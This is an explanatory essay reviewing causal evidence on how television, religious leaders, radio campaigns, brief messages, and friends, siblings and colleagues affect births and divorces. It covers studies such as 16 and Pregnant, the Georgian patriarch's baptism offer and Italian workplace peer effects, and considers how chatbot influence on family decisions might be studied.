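In June 2009 the American channel MTV began showing *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about pregnant teenagers. In 2015 the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine estimated that the series and its spin-offs had reduced teenage births by 4.3% by the end of 2010. *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, 2018) points out that this would be a quarter of the total decline in that period.

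MTV broadcast *16 and Pregnant* nationally, so Kearney and Levine could not compare places with and without the show. Comparing places by how many young people watched it could have been misleading, because teenagers' interest in a show about pregnancy might itself depend on how common teenage pregnancy was where they lived. Kearney and Levine instead used MTV's ratings among 12- to 24-year-olds in the year before the show began, since places where young people already watched a lot of MTV were likely to have more viewers for the show.

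They applied this to 205 local television markets and counted births by the quarter in which the pregnancy began, from 2005 to 2010. Teenage births fell faster after the launch in markets with high MTV ratings. They estimated a drop of 2.4% for each ratings point, or each additional 1% of young people who watched. Given the size of the audience, that amounted to a 4.3% drop nationally.

This design depends on parallel trends between markets that watched a lot of MTV and markets that watched little.

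### Moving the launch date

Jaeger and colleagues ran placebo tests of this assumption by pretending that the show had started earlier. They kept the same MTV ratings and the same method, with 18 quarters of births before each false launch and six after it. Some of their results are below, with the real launch for comparison:

| Launch date | Change in teenage births per ratings point | 95% confidence interval |
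|---|---|---|
| July 2005 (false) | −1.6% | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| July 2006 (false) | −2.0% | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| January 2007 (false) | −2.2% | −4.2 to −0.2 |
| January 2008 (false) | −1.6% | −3.5 to +0.4 |
| July 2009 (real) | −2.4% | −4.2 to −0.5 |

All eleven false launch dates produced negative estimates, most of them not much smaller than the estimate for the real launch. Teenage births were apparently already falling faster in the markets where people watched more MTV.

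The statistical case is weaker than it may look. Jaeger and colleagues count nine of the eleven estimates in their simpler version of the test as significant, but only four pass the usual 5% threshold, and none passes after a strict correction for running eleven tests. The tests also overlap heavily, since moving the launch by one quarter leaves most of the data unchanged. But the estimate for the real launch isn't very precise either, and the method is a poor guide to the show's effect if it gives nearly the same answer for a launch that never happened.

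Jaeger and colleagues also offer an explanation based on differences between ethnic groups. Between 2005 and 2010, births fell by 1.9% a year among white teenagers, 2.9% among Black teenagers and 6.3% among Hispanic teenagers. In the quarter of markets with the highest MTV ratings, 20% of the female population was Black, compared with 8% in the quarter with the lowest. The recession that began shortly before the show may have affected these groups differently. When Jaeger and colleagues allowed birth trends to vary with a market's ethnic make-up and unemployment in 2005, the show's estimated effect shrank to about a tenth of its original size.

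### What Kearney and Levine reply

Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, answered an earlier version of this critique. They note that their critics reproduced every result in the original article, so the dispute is about interpretation. They concede that trends differed in the early and mid-2000s and that a false launch in those years can produce a false effect. But they argue that births in high-MTV markets stayed on their existing path around a false launch in 2006, whereas they dropped below it in 2009.

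This argument is reasonable because a steady trend can't explain a sudden drop. But the drop is hard to see. Jaeger and colleagues argue that it stands out mainly because Kearney and Levine measured everything relative to the year just before the launch. The recession could also have changed the trend at about the same time.

Kearney and Levine also ran their own placebo test, using a false launch date of January 2008 and only data from 2005 onward. The estimate was −1.3 and not statistically significant, compared with −3.6 for the real launch on the same scale. But its confidence interval runs from −4.6 to +2.0, so the test could easily have missed a false effect as large as the estimate for the real launch.

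In a second reply, *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, Kearney and Levine (2018) object that the added trends overfit the data. A market's ethnic make-up is closely related to how much MTV its young people watched, so adjusting for ethnic make-up can remove a real effect of MTV viewing. They also point out that births among white teenagers seem to have followed parallel trends before the show, and that they found a significant effect in this group. Jaeger and colleagues find that this effect disappears once each market has its own straight-line trend. Kearney and Levine respond that, with only six years of data, such trends leave too little variation to detect an effect.

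Their best evidence comes from a 2016 draft by their critics, Jaeger and colleagues. When the critics let births in each market follow a separate curved trend, the show still appeared to reduce births by 1.6% per ratings point. With this adjustment, false launches no longer produced significant drops in any test that used only data from 2000 onwards. Jaeger and colleagues left these results out of the 2018 version. If these estimates are right, the national effect would be about 2.9% instead of 4.3%. However, one false launch produced a significant rise in births with the same adjustment, and with data from 2001 to 2012 the estimate for the real show was only 0.8% and could have been due to chance.

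The two sides also disagree about what viewers did online. Kearney and Levine found that Google searches and tweets about birth control rose when new episodes aired. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, report that the association becomes insignificant or negative once the analysis includes periods without new episodes. Kearney and Levine call this part of their work secondary, but they stand by it and cite many tweets like "watching 16 and Pregnant makes me want to take birth control." Such tweets are decent evidence that the show made some viewers think about contraception, but they don't show how many went on to use it or how many would have done so anyway.

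The show may well have prevented some births, as Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge. But the data are consistent with either an effect of a few per cent or no effect, so 4.3% is not a reliable benchmark for how much media can affect birth rates.

### When everyone gets a product at once

Better statistics would not have fully solved this problem. Globo reached Brazil's towns over two decades, and hills kept Western television out of Dresden, so researchers could observe places without the signal. But MTV launched its show everywhere on the same day, so no group of teenagers could serve as an unexposed comparison, according to a summary of the dispute by the research institute IZA. Researchers could only compare heavier with lighter viewing, and people who watch more MTV differ in many other ways.

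Studies of most chatbots would have the same problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT across the United States on a single day in November 2022. A researcher could compare cities where many people use it with cities where few do, but the heavy-use cities probably have more students, graduates and office workers, whose plans for marriage and children may already have been changing. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to AI, births were falling by 2% a year in the heavy-use cities and by 1% a year in the others. After three years, births would have fallen by about 3 percentage points more in the heavy-use cities, and the whole gap would appear as an effect of ChatGPT in a simple difference-in-differences analysis.

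Events that coincide with a launch can also distort estimates of its effect. *16 and Pregnant* first aired during a deep recession, and ChatGPT was released just after a steep rise in American mortgage rates, which may have led some couples to postpone buying a home and having a baby. Checking earlier years can help show whether places were already on different trends, but it can't separate a product's effect from that of a shock that came at the same time. A company could avoid both problems by releasing a feature in some randomly chosen places before others.

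## Celebrities, religious leaders and planned campaigns

The Brazilian soap operas appear to have lowered births without anyone intending it. A pope who preaches against contraception and a charity that pays for radio spots promoting it are both deliberately trying to change what people do. Their success may depend on who is speaking, what listeners already want, and whether listeners can act on what they hear.

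### Celebrities

There appear to be no convincing causal studies of how celebrities affect births, marriages or divorces, though people sometimes say that a royal wedding or a film star's pregnancy led many others to do the same. Such a study would be hard to do because news of a celebrity's divorce reaches the whole country at once, as MTV's series did, and any imitators would take months or years to appear in the records.

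Medical tests are easier to study because people can book one the next day. In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* about having both breasts removed after a test found a dangerous mutation in one of her BRCA genes. Desai and Jena (2016), in *Do celebrity endorsements matter?*, found that the daily rate of BRCA testing among insured American women was 64% higher in the three weeks after the article than in the three weeks before. They found no rise in mastectomies over the following months. In England, attendance for cervical screening rose sharply after the reality-television star Jade Goody announced that she had cervical cancer. Attendance peaked around her death in March 2009 and had returned close to normal by that summer.

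A celebrity can get people to take a quick, easy step within days, but the effect may be gone within months. Marrying or having a child is more like having the surgery than taking the test, which is a reason to expect celebrities to have little influence on those decisions.

### The Pope in Brazil

Pope John Paul II toured Brazil in October 1991 and spoke about fertility in his speeches. A national health survey happened to be interviewing women in the weeks before, during and after the visit. In *Persuasion*, Bassi and Rasul (2017) used this timing as a natural experiment, comparing women interviewed before the visit with women interviewed later. They found that intentions to use contraception fell by more than 40%.

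The comparison works if the date of a woman's interview was unrelated to her views. That is plausible but not certain. Survey teams usually move from one area to the next, so women interviewed later may live in different kinds of places.

Bassi and Rasul then used later surveys to study births in the five years on either side of the visit. Births rose nine months after it, making that birth cohort 1.6% larger. But women did not end up with more children, so the visit affected only the timing of births. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the Pope's message had no real lasting influence on what Brazilians believed or did.

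Some of the gap between 40% and 1.6% is to be expected, since a woman who no longer plans to use contraception in future may be pregnant, sterilised or single. Some women may also have told interviewers what seemed proper in the weeks around a papal visit. Either way, stated intentions were a very poor guide to births. A study that asked people about their family plans after a conversation with an assistant could exaggerate the assistant's influence just as badly.

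Evidence from other papal visits is mixed. In Italy, recorded abortions fell after visits. If the number of pregnancies had stayed the same, this should have raised births by about 3.7% six or seven months later. Births did not detectably rise, and the data rule out an increase of much more than 1.2%. Perhaps couples took more care to avoid pregnancy, or some abortions went unrecorded.

A working paper on 13 countries gives more support to the idea of papal influence. According to the Kellogg Institute, a research centre at the University of Notre Dame, the paper estimates that papal visits led to between 220,000 and 251,000 additional births in the following two to five years. Births rose most where the Pope had spoken about marriage, or about abortion and contraception, and fell where he had condemned premarital sex. This variation is some evidence that his message persuaded people. However,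 the effects were strongest in non-Catholic, wealthy and highly educated households, which one would not expect to obey a pope. Perhaps he could change their behaviour more because they weren't already following the Church's teaching, or perhaps something else was changing in those households.

### The patriarch's offer

The best-known claim that one person raised a country's birth rate comes from Georgia, a small former Soviet republic where about 84% of people are Orthodox Christians. In late 2007 the head of the Georgian Orthodox Church, Patriarch Ilia II, announced that he would personally baptise every third or later child born to a married Orthodox couple, and become the child's godfather. About 94% of Georgians regarded him as the most trusted man in the country, according to survey data cited by Lanchava (2014), in *Does Religious Activity Affect Childbearing Decisions?*

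Lanchava's *Did the Patriarch Cause a Baby Boom in Georgia?* reports that births rose from about 49,000 in 2007 to 57,000 in 2008 and 63,000 in 2009. The Church called the increase a miracle. The head of the civil registry attributed it to the economy, which had been growing by about 10% a year.

In the Institute for Family Studies' *In Georgia, a Religiously-Inspired Baby Boom?*, Lyman Stone argues that Patriarch Ilia's baptism offer raised births. Births of every order rose at first. From 2009 first births declined and second births stayed flat, but third births kept rising, and they nearly doubled between 2007 and 2010. All of the increase was among married couples, while births to unmarried women fell. By the time Stone wrote, Ilia had baptised more than 30,000 children, or about a third of all third and later births since the offer began.

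Stone later joined Chung and colleagues in a more formal analysis, which Keshelava and Surguladze (2026) summarise in *Fertility Trends in Georgia*. They compared Georgia with a "synthetic" Georgia, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to follow Georgia's path before the announcement. The real Georgia's total fertility rate was about 0.3 children per woman higher, an increase of 17% to 20%. Chung and colleagues estimated that there were 30,000 to 40,000 extra births between 2008 and 2013.

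They also used survey data in a difference-in-differences analysis. Among married Georgian Orthodox women, the yearly chance of a birth rose by 3.5 percentage points, or 42%, and the chance of a third birth by 0.8 points, or 80%. The percentage rise was larger for third births because they were rare to begin with, but they made up only 23% of the total increase (0.8 / 3.5). Most of the additional children were therefore first or second babies, whom the patriarch had not offered to baptise.

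Supporters can explain this. Couples who hoped for a third child may have hurried to have their first two, since Ilia was already in his seventies and a successor might have dropped the custom. The campaign may also have made having children more popular in general. But an economic boom alone would also raise first and second births.

### Reasons for doubt

The offer may have come too late to explain all of the 8,000 additional births in 2008. A couple who conceived just after an October announcement would have had their baby in July 2008. If the offer caused all the additional births, and none came before July, births in the second half of the year must have been about a third higher than before. That is just about possible, because births in 2009 were 29% above their 2007 level. But Keshelava and Surguladze date the announcement to December, which would leave only three or four months of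 2008 for the increase. A fall in abortions could have raised births sooner, because pregnancies already under way would have continued. Unless that happened, something else was probably raising births as well.

The offer could also have changed the recorded figures without adding births. It covered only children whose parents were married and had registered the birth, which gave parents a reason to do both. If an unmarried couple expecting a baby married to qualify, their baby would be counted as a married birth instead of an unmarried one. Stone's contrast between married and unmarried births is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Keshelava and Surguladze mention better birth registration among the other possible causes of the increase. Stone uses figures adjusted for missing births, which should remove some of this error but perhaps not all.

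Lanchava tested the offer directly and found no effect. He used household surveys covering 2000 to 2010 to compare Orthodox families with the country's minorities, mainly Armenians and Azerbaijanis, who had little reason to care what the patriarch offered. Among Orthodox families with at least two children, the yearly chance of another birth fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the minorities.

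This is weak evidence against an effect, because the estimate is so imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.8. The average chance was 2.4%, so births could have risen by a third without Lanchava detecting it. His summary statistics imply that the minority families in the sample had only about 60 third or later births in eleven years. The two groups also had different trends in 2004–2006, before the offer. Lanchava adjusts for these trends but says this doesn't fully solve the problem. His results do count against an increase as large as 80%, though not against a smaller one.

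### More births, or earlier ones?

Even a real rise in births may have been partly a timing effect, and Stone accepts that couples may have brought births forward. The University of Puget Sound's *Patriarchs, Proclamations and Procreation, or What Professors Do on Their Sabbaticals* (2020) described a separate project on this question. In its preliminary graphs, births among different ethnic and religious groups appeared to diverge at about the time of the announcement, but it had not yet tested the difference statistically.

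If the baptisms had only led couples to have children sooner, births should later have fallen below their earlier trend. First births did decline after 2009, which is consistent with this. But the total fertility rate stayed high for years, and briefly exceeded the replacement level of about 2.1 in the mid-2010s before falling again after 2016, which is a long time for a pure timing effect to last. However, Georgia extended paid parental leave and raised its payments to parents in 2013 and 2014, so the effect of the baptisms can't be isolated in the later years.

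Better evidence should now be available, because a woman who was 30 when the baptisms began is now about 48 and unlikely to have more children. Researchers could compare the final family sizes of Orthodox and minority women who were in their thirties at the time, although they would still need to account for the groups' different trends.

The offer probably raised third births somewhat and brought some other births forward, but the economy and better records probably account for a good part of the 0.3 children per woman. Ilia died in March 2026. *Massentaufen in Georgien* (2026) reports that his successor, Shio III, has continued the mass baptisms, and JAMnews' *‘You cannot build happiness on abortion’* reports that he warned about family life and population in his first sermon. If the custom now loses its appeal, that would suggest that parents valued Ilia himself more than the office.

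### Radio campaigns

Researchers can test radio campaigns in randomized experiments, which they can't do with a patriarch's influence. The best such experiment took place in Burkina Faso, where Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2021), in *The Media or the Message?*, worked with 16 community radio stations. Half of the stations, chosen at random, broadcast an intensive campaign about modern contraception for two and a half years. The researchers also gave radios to randomly selected women who had none, both inside and outside the campaign areas.

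Modern contraceptive use rose by about six percentage points, or a fifth, in the campaign areas. Giving women free radios raised contraceptive use by about six points in those areas but lowered it by about five elsewhere, where the women who received them also became more conservative about the roles of men and women. Whether the radios raised or lowered contraceptive use therefore depended on what was broadcast. This is better evidence on the effect of content than anything from Brazil, because researchers randomly assigned both the radios and the stations that carried the campaign.

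Sixteen stations is still a small number. Wider use of contraception may also lengthen the gaps between births, as in the Indian villages, without making families smaller.

From 1993, Tanzania's national radio station broadcast *Twende na Wakati* ("Let's Go with the Times"), a serial written to promote family planning and prevent AIDS. The transmitter at Dodoma carried other programmes until 1995, so the area around it could serve as a comparison. In *Effects of an Entertainment-Education Radio Soap Opera on Family Planning Behavior in Tanzania*, Rogers, Vaughan and colleagues (1999) found that contraceptive use rose where people could hear the serial but not around Dodoma. It then rose there too once the broadcasts began. This second rise supports the idea that the serial had an effect, because a permanent difference between Dodoma and the rest of the country would not explain it. But the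 study had only one comparison area, a weakness it shares with the German survey around Dresden.

### A one-minute message about day care

The experiment most similar to getting advice from a chatbot took place in Italy, where a brief online message appeared to raise births years later. In November 2011 a survey company questioned 1,503 women aged 20 to 40. It showed one randomly chosen group three short texts reporting research findings that children who had attended day care were more independent, did better at school and earned more as adults. A second group watched a one-minute video of children playing, painting and eating at a day-care centre while a voice read the same texts. A third group received no information.

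In 2017 the company questioned the women again and reached 333 of them. Galasso (2024), in *The Role of Salience and Memory in Fertility Decisions*, combined the text and video groups and counted the children born since August 2012, including current pregnancies. The table uses his averages to work out the approximate number of children in each group:

| | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Women reached in 2017 | 112 | 221 |
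| Said in 2011 that they intended to have a child within three years | 72% | 61% |
| Children since August 2012 | 29 | 69 |
| Children per woman | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The difference of 0.05 children per woman amounts to about twelve children and could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for the women's characteristics raises it to 0.11, largely because fewer women in the message group had intended to have a child, but the difference is still only marginally significant.

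The stronger results are for subgroups. Among women who intended to have a child, the message's effect was about 0.17 children per woman, which was 0.19 more than among those who didn't. The effect was also larger for women who were already mothers. Yet in 2017, those who had seen the message knew no more about the benefits of day care than those who hadn't.

Galasso's explanation is that the images mattered more than the facts. A message about happy, successful children may bring back pleasant memories in a mother, or in a woman who has already imagined becoming one, and make it easier for her to picture having a baby. It would have little effect on a woman with no such memories or plans. This fits research on how people imagine the future, and a reminder plausibly works best on someone who already wants to act.

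But there is a simpler explanation for why the women did not remember the message, which is that it had no effect on them. The other steps that one would expect along the way are missing too. The message did not change women's intentions to have a child when they answered the first survey. It did make highly educated women more likely to say that they would use day care, but the follow-up found no effect on whether children actually attended it. (That last comparison covers only 76 children, so it could have missed an effect.)

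Another problem is that the company lost 78% of the women between the surveys. Reassuringly, almost exactly two thirds of those it reached had seen the message, as one would expect if the message did not affect who answered. However, the gap in intentions between the groups shows that the remaining women were less alike than randomisation should have made them. Galasso argues that the gap works against his finding, because the message group wanted fewer children to begin with. That is true of the average effect but less reassuring for the subgroups, because the survey asked about intentions just after showing the message. If the women who said yes in the message group were fewer but more determined, they would have had more children than those who said yes in the other group, even if the message had no effect.

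The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Galasso's figures imply that women who intended to have a child but saw no message had roughly 0.3 children each over the period, so an additional 0.17 would be an increase of about half. That is nearly ten times the effect of years of evening soap operas in Brazil, which lowered yearly births by 5% or 6%, and it came from one minute of video. Like the Indian study, the experiment had low statistical power, and its estimate is only just statistically significant. The experiment would have needed more than 20,000 women in each group to detect a 5% change in births reliably.

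The Italian result is therefore an interesting idea with weak evidence behind it. A larger replication would be cheap compared with most family policies.

### Trust, intentions and means

Trust in the speaker does not explain why some of these efforts worked and others failed. Brazilians revered the Pope, but the effect of his visit faded. Burkina Faso's radio spots had no comparable authority behind them, yet they changed behaviour for as long as the experiment lasted. If the patriarch did better than the Pope, one reason may be that he offered couples who had a third child a ceremony and a famous godfather. The Pope offered no similar reward to Brazilians who followed his advice.

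Existing intentions probably matter more. Keshelava and Surguladze report that in surveys from 2010 to 2019, about half of Georgians named three children as the ideal number, well above what most families had. These surveys began after the baptisms did, so the campaign may have affected the answers, but preferences that stable probably predate it. The patriarch asked for something many couples already wanted, whereas the Pope asked Brazilians to reverse a change they had been making for decades. Galasso's subgroup results, if real, would also fit this pattern.

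People also need the means to act. The Burkina Faso campaign promoted something a woman could get from a clinic, while a third child in Georgia meant years of expense. That is one reason to think the growing economy and the patriarch's offer may have worked together. Willingness and means can reinforce each other elsewhere too. *How religion shapes fertility responses to pronatalist policies* (IZA World of Labor, 2025) argues that people's religious upbringing may have shaped how they responded to the same maternity benefits after a 1982 reform in the Soviet Baltic republics.

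Assistants seem well placed to help people who already intend to act and need the means. A woman who asks one whether she can afford a second child is usually already thinking about having one, and the assistant can explain parental leave or find a nursery. It only has to sway a decision she was already close to making. Nobody knows how many people are that close at any time, and some of those it sways would have made the same choice a year later.

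## Friends, siblings and colleagues

Before chatbots, people unsure about having a child or leaving a husband talked to a sister, a friend or a colleague. Friends, siblings and colleagues can influence these decisions by example as well as advice, since they marry, divorce and have children themselves. Births and divorces cluster among people who know one another, but it is hard to tell how much of the clustering comes from influence.

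### Why friends' lives look alike

Suppose Anna has a baby a year after her friend Maria. Maria's baby may have made Anna want one, or shown her that she could manage, which researchers call influence. The two women may instead have become or stayed friends because both wanted children young (selection), or a nursery may have opened in the town where they both live (shared context). Persuading Maria to wait would have made a difference to Anna only if the explanation was influence.

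In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described a further difficulty he called the reflection problem. Someone who knows nothing about mirrors can't tell whether a person's movements cause the reflection's or the reverse. Similarly, if Anna and Maria influence each other over the same years, data on their children's births can't show who influenced whom.

Comparing people with their group's average makes influence even harder to detect, because the average includes their own behaviour. If 8% of workers in one office have a baby each year and 2% do in another, a randomly chosen worker in the first office is, by arithmetic, more likely to have one, even if colleagues don't influence each other.

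To tell whether one person's births influence another's, researchers need something that changes the first person's births and affects the second person only through those births. Economists call this an instrument. Several of the best-known studies don't have one.

### Friends and sisters

In *Does Fertility Behavior Spread among Friends?*, Balbo and Barban (2014) followed 1,726 American women from school to about the age of 30. They paired each woman with former schoolmates, which gave 1,357 pairs who were still friends after leaving school and 5,899 pairs who had never been friends. The women in the second group had also grown up in the same places, so comparing the two groups helps separate the influence of friends from the effect of a shared background.

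A woman's chance of becoming a mother rose after a friend's first birth, peaking about two years later. At the sample's average monthly chance of a first birth, the main estimate implies an increase of roughly half. A birth to a schoolmate who wasn't a friend made no significant difference once the researchers adjusted for selection.

That adjustment is the weak point. Balbo and Barban modelled who stays friends with whom, partly from how close together the women lived, and assumed that living close together doesn't itself make their births more alike. But neighbours often face similar rents and use the same nurseries, which could affect when they have children. A friendship between a woman who wants a baby at 21 and one who doesn't may also have ended before the researchers counted it.

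The effect was significant only for pregnancies that the women said they had intended, as one would expect if friends affect decisions. But the estimates for intended and unintended pregnancies don't differ significantly, and the women reported their intentions afterwards.

Siblings don't choose one another, which removes one source of similarity, but they share genes, parents and often a home town. Kuziemko (2006), in *Is Having Babies Contagious?*, studied 1,817 siblings from 823 American families and compared the same person at different times, so permanent differences between families cancel out. The chance of having a child rose by about 15% in the two years after the birth of a niece or nephew. It did not rise beforehand, as it might have if a family event had affected both siblings. It also did not fall below normal later, so Kuziemko argues that people were not just having children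 sooner.

The increase was about 30% after a sister had a child and roughly zero after a brother did. Kuziemko attributes this to mothers having more say than fathers over who gets advice and outgrown clothes and who they spend time with. This seems plausible, especially since the effect was also larger among siblings who lived in the same state or had grown up in poorer families. The difference between sisters and brothers is also hard to explain by shared circumstances alone, which should link people to their brothers as well.

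Balbo and Barban report that Torkild Lyngstad and Alexia Prskawetz found a similar pattern in Norway. People were much more likely to have a first child if a sibling had recently had a baby, but this had almost no connection with whether they had a second. First-time parents have the most to learn and gain the most from raising children alongside others.

Most of the evidence on poorer countries concerns contraception. Kuziemko describes research in rural Kenya by Jere Behrman, Hans-Peter Kohler and Susan Watkins, who tracked the same people over time and found that they were more likely to use contraception when someone in their circle used it. The three researchers acknowledge that this link may not show influence, because a woman who has already decided that she wants no more children may start talking to women who use contraception.

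### Third children by chance

When one sibling has an extra child by chance, researchers can see whether the other sibling's family grows too. Hart and Cools (2019), in *Identifying interaction effects using random fertility shocks*, used two sources of chance variation in Norwegian registers covering about 170,000 people. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are about five percentage points more likely to have a third, and parents who have twins at the second birth have a third child whether or not they planned to.

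The table gives the estimated effect of a sibling's third child on a person's own number of children, ten years after the sibling's second birth. The first column is the plain correlation, and the brackets hold 95% confidence intervals:

| | Correlation | Third child after two of the same sex | Third child through twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firstborn men | 0.11 | 0.23 (−0.08 to 0.53) | 0.07 (−0.08 to 0.21) |
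| Secondborn men | 0.07 | 0.04 (−0.27 to 0.35) | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.08) |
| Firstborn women | 0.12 | 0.36 (0.01 to 0.71) | 0.03 (−0.11 to 0.16) |
| Secondborn women | 0.11 | 0.08 (−0.22 to 0.37) | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.13) |

Hart and Cools conclude that there is no clear effect, except perhaps among firstborn women, and that similarity between siblings does not prove influence. They add that their estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from the plain correlations.

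Combining the four groups helps a little. Weighted by precision, the twin estimates average about 0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.07. That is below the average correlation of 0.10, so siblings probably resemble each other partly for reasons other than influence. But when twins bring a third child, that child is unplanned and the twins are exhausting to raise, so a sibling who sees this may not feel encouraged to have children. The same-sex estimates concern wanted children and average about 0.16, with an interval from roughly zero to 0.32, so wanted births may spread between siblings even if twin births don't.

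A friend having a baby can also make someone less likely to have one, though the evidence on teenagers is mixed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Could Peer Influence Be a Cause of the Global Baby Bust?* reports a study of American teenagers by Jason Fletcher and Olga Yakusheva, in which a girl's chance of pregnancy was two to five percentage points higher when pregnancies among her classmates were ten points more common. But Hart and Cools note that when the same two researchers used miscarriages as a natural experiment, the results suggested that a close friend's teenage birth made a girl less likely to have a baby. A Norwegian study of teenage births that also used a natural experiment pointed to the opposite effect. Seeing a friend struggle with a baby at 16 presumably influences people differently from seeing a sister enjoy one at 30.

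### Colleagues

Studying colleagues can help researchers avoid the reflection problem, because each colleague has a family that the others mostly don't know. Population Europe's *Do Close Individuals Influence Each Other’s Fertility Decisions?* describes how Zafer Buyukkececi and other researchers used this in registers of the whole Dutch population. If someone's sister has a baby, that person may then want one, and their baby may influence colleagues who have no direct contact with the sister. The researchers also used births among a sibling's colleagues to study influence between siblings.

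One study found that both siblings and colleagues influenced whether people became parents. According to The Society Pages, siblings had the stronger effect, but people have more colleagues than siblings, so colleagues may matter as much in total. Colleagues' effect was significant only between women. The results could still be misleading if a colleague's sister lives in the same town as everyone else and had her baby for the same local reasons.

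The largest workplace study, *Workplace Peer Effects in Fertility Decisions* (De Paola, Nisticò and Scoppa, 2025), uses 11 million yearly observations of workers in Italy. A law of March 2015 made it easier for firms there with more than 15 employees to dismiss people hired from then on, and people hired on these terms had fewer children. Workers already in their jobs kept the old protection. The study examines whether these longer-serving workers also had fewer children when more of their colleagues were new hires. Each worker typically had 23 colleagues, defined as people of similar age in the same type of job at the same workplace.

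When births among colleagues rose by one percentage point, a worker's own chance of having a child the next year rose by 0.40 points, about a tenth of the average yearly chance of 3.7%. As a placebo test, De Paola et al. repeated the analysis with employees at other sites of the same firm, whom the worker would rarely meet. The estimate was 0.06 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.34 for actual colleagues in those firms.

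This is good evidence against the idea that a company-wide policy explains everything. It is weaker evidence against workplace worry as an explanation, since people whose colleagues have insecure jobs may start to fear for their own. De Paola and colleagues tried a different instrument, the share of colleagues living in municipalities with public childcare, and got 0.47. But colleagues often live in the same towns and could use the same nurseries.

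The estimates for women give another reason for caution. The overall estimate is 0.32, which is higher than the estimates for both women without children (0.21) and mothers (−0.44). An effect for a whole group should normally lie between the effects for its parts. The overall figure may therefore partly reflect which women already had children, since mothers had a much higher chance of another birth than childless women had of a first.

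The studies also disagree about who influences whom. Dutch women responded to female colleagues. In Italy, men responded more than women, and both sexes responded more to male colleagues. De Paola and colleagues suggest that women see what motherhood does to a female colleague's career, which weakens the effect. They also mention studies that found positive effects in Sweden and Germany and a negative one in Denmark. Colleagues probably do affect births, but 0.40 looks like a high estimate, and the effect could be negative in another country.

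### Divorce

The evidence on divorce is weaker. McDermott, Fowler and Christakis (2013), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, found that divorces cluster among friends and friends of friends. They used the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running medical study in Massachusetts whose records include information on participants' friends and relatives. CBS News, in *Study: Divorce May Be Contagious*, reports that a person's risk of divorce is 75% higher if a friend has divorced and 33% higher if a friend's friend has. McDermott and colleagues also report that couples became less susceptible to their friends' divorces with each child they had.

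However, people choose their friends, so friends may both divorce because they are alike. Suppose people who are quicker to leave an unhappy marriage tend to become friends. If one of them divorces in 2001 and her friend in 2004, the first divorce predicts the second, although neither woman influenced the other. Adjusting for age, education and income doesn't help, because nobody has measured how quick each person is to leave. The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that data on friendships and behaviour can't usually separate influence from similarity without strong extra assumptions. The 75% could therefore be mostly due to influence or mostly due to people choosing friends like themselves.

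Studies of siblings avoid the problem that people choose their friends, but siblings still share a background. The Institute for Family Studies' *How Divorce May Spread Between Siblings* describes a study that adjusted for age at marriage, education, income and the parents' own divorce, and included a small sample of twins to allow for shared genes. This is better evidence than the friendship data, but it has nothing like the chance events in the Norwegian study of births. It's hard to think of a chance event that would end one sister's marriage without affecting the other sister in some other way. A sister's divorce probably makes some difference to how a woman thinks about her own marriage, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much.

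### The social multiplier

If people do influence one another, any outside push on births has a larger effect in the end than at the start. Suppose each person's chance of having a child follows this rule:

own chance = own reasons + *b* × average chance among peers

Here *b* is how much a person's chance moves when the peers' average moves by one unit. In a large group whose members are one another's peers, taking the average of both sides gives

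average chance = average reasons + *b* × average chance

and therefore

average chance = average reasons / (1 − *b*)

Suppose something changes people's own reasons enough to lower births by one per 100 women. With *b* = 0.2, births fall by a further 0.2 per 100 as friends respond, then by 0.04 as their friends respond, and so on, for a total fall of 1.25 per 100. In general, the initial fall is multiplied by 1/(1 − *b*), which is called the social multiplier. The Italian estimate of *b*, 0.40, would give a multiplier of 1.67.

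Kuziemko's 15% comes to between 0.02 and 0.03 additional births over two years for each niece or nephew, and is not the *b* in this formula. The Italian 0.40 is the effect of a whole group of 23 colleagues, so each colleague's baby adds about 0.017 births per co-worker, nearly as much as a sibling's. A sister presumably matters far more than the average colleague, which is another reason to think the Italian figure is too high (or Kuziemko's is too low). A *b* of around 0.2 for births seems a fair guess, though anything from zero to 0.4 is possible.

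The formula fails if *b* is 1 or more, because each round would be at least as large as the last and the total would never settle. A more likely problem is that it overstates the total change if *b* comes from a correlation that includes selection or shared context. If *b* is negative, as with the teenagers who saw their friends struggle, the multiplier is below 1 and peers dampen the original change.

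Friends' influence peaked about two years after a birth, so the second round of births would come about two years after the first, and the third about four years after it, when some of the women may be too old to have a child. A study that stops after a year will measure little beyond the first round. If friends only bring one another's births forward, the multiplier enlarges the effect on when people have children but doesn't change how many they have.

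The Brazilian soap opera studies compared whole areas, so their estimates already include the effect of whatever women said to their neighbours about the heroines. Multiplying those estimates by 1.25 would count that influence twice. An experiment on randomly chosen individuals scattered across a country misses most of the effect of this talk, so the multiplier is appropriate there.

### What a chatbot shares with a friend

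A chatbot can do several things that make friends influential. It can hold a private conversation, and some products store earlier ones, so a user needn't explain the marriage from the beginning each time. Unlike a soap opera, it can also respond to the user's own case. A woman can describe her rent, her age and her husband's reluctance, and get an answer about those.

But many of the ways in which friends seem to affect births depend on the friend having children. Balbo and Barban list comparison with people like oneself, learning from their experience, and sharing the costs of parenthood. A chatbot has no children, so users can't compare themselves with it, and it can't leave them the last in their group without a baby. Nor can it pass on a pram or mind a toddler. If Kuziemko is right that practical help explains why sisters affect births and brothers don't, a chatbot would lack a large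 part of this influence.

That leaves learning, where a chatbot may do better than a friend in some ways. It can explain parental leave to someone whose friends are all childless. But it can't let the user see firsthand whether someone they know well is coping.

In a divorce, friends also often know both spouses and have to live with the outcome, whereas a chatbot has only one side of the story and bears none of the consequences. A friend who says "leave him" may have the wife on her sofa for a month, and may lose the husband's friendship. This probably makes some friends too cautious, but it also gives them a reason to ask whether the story is complete.

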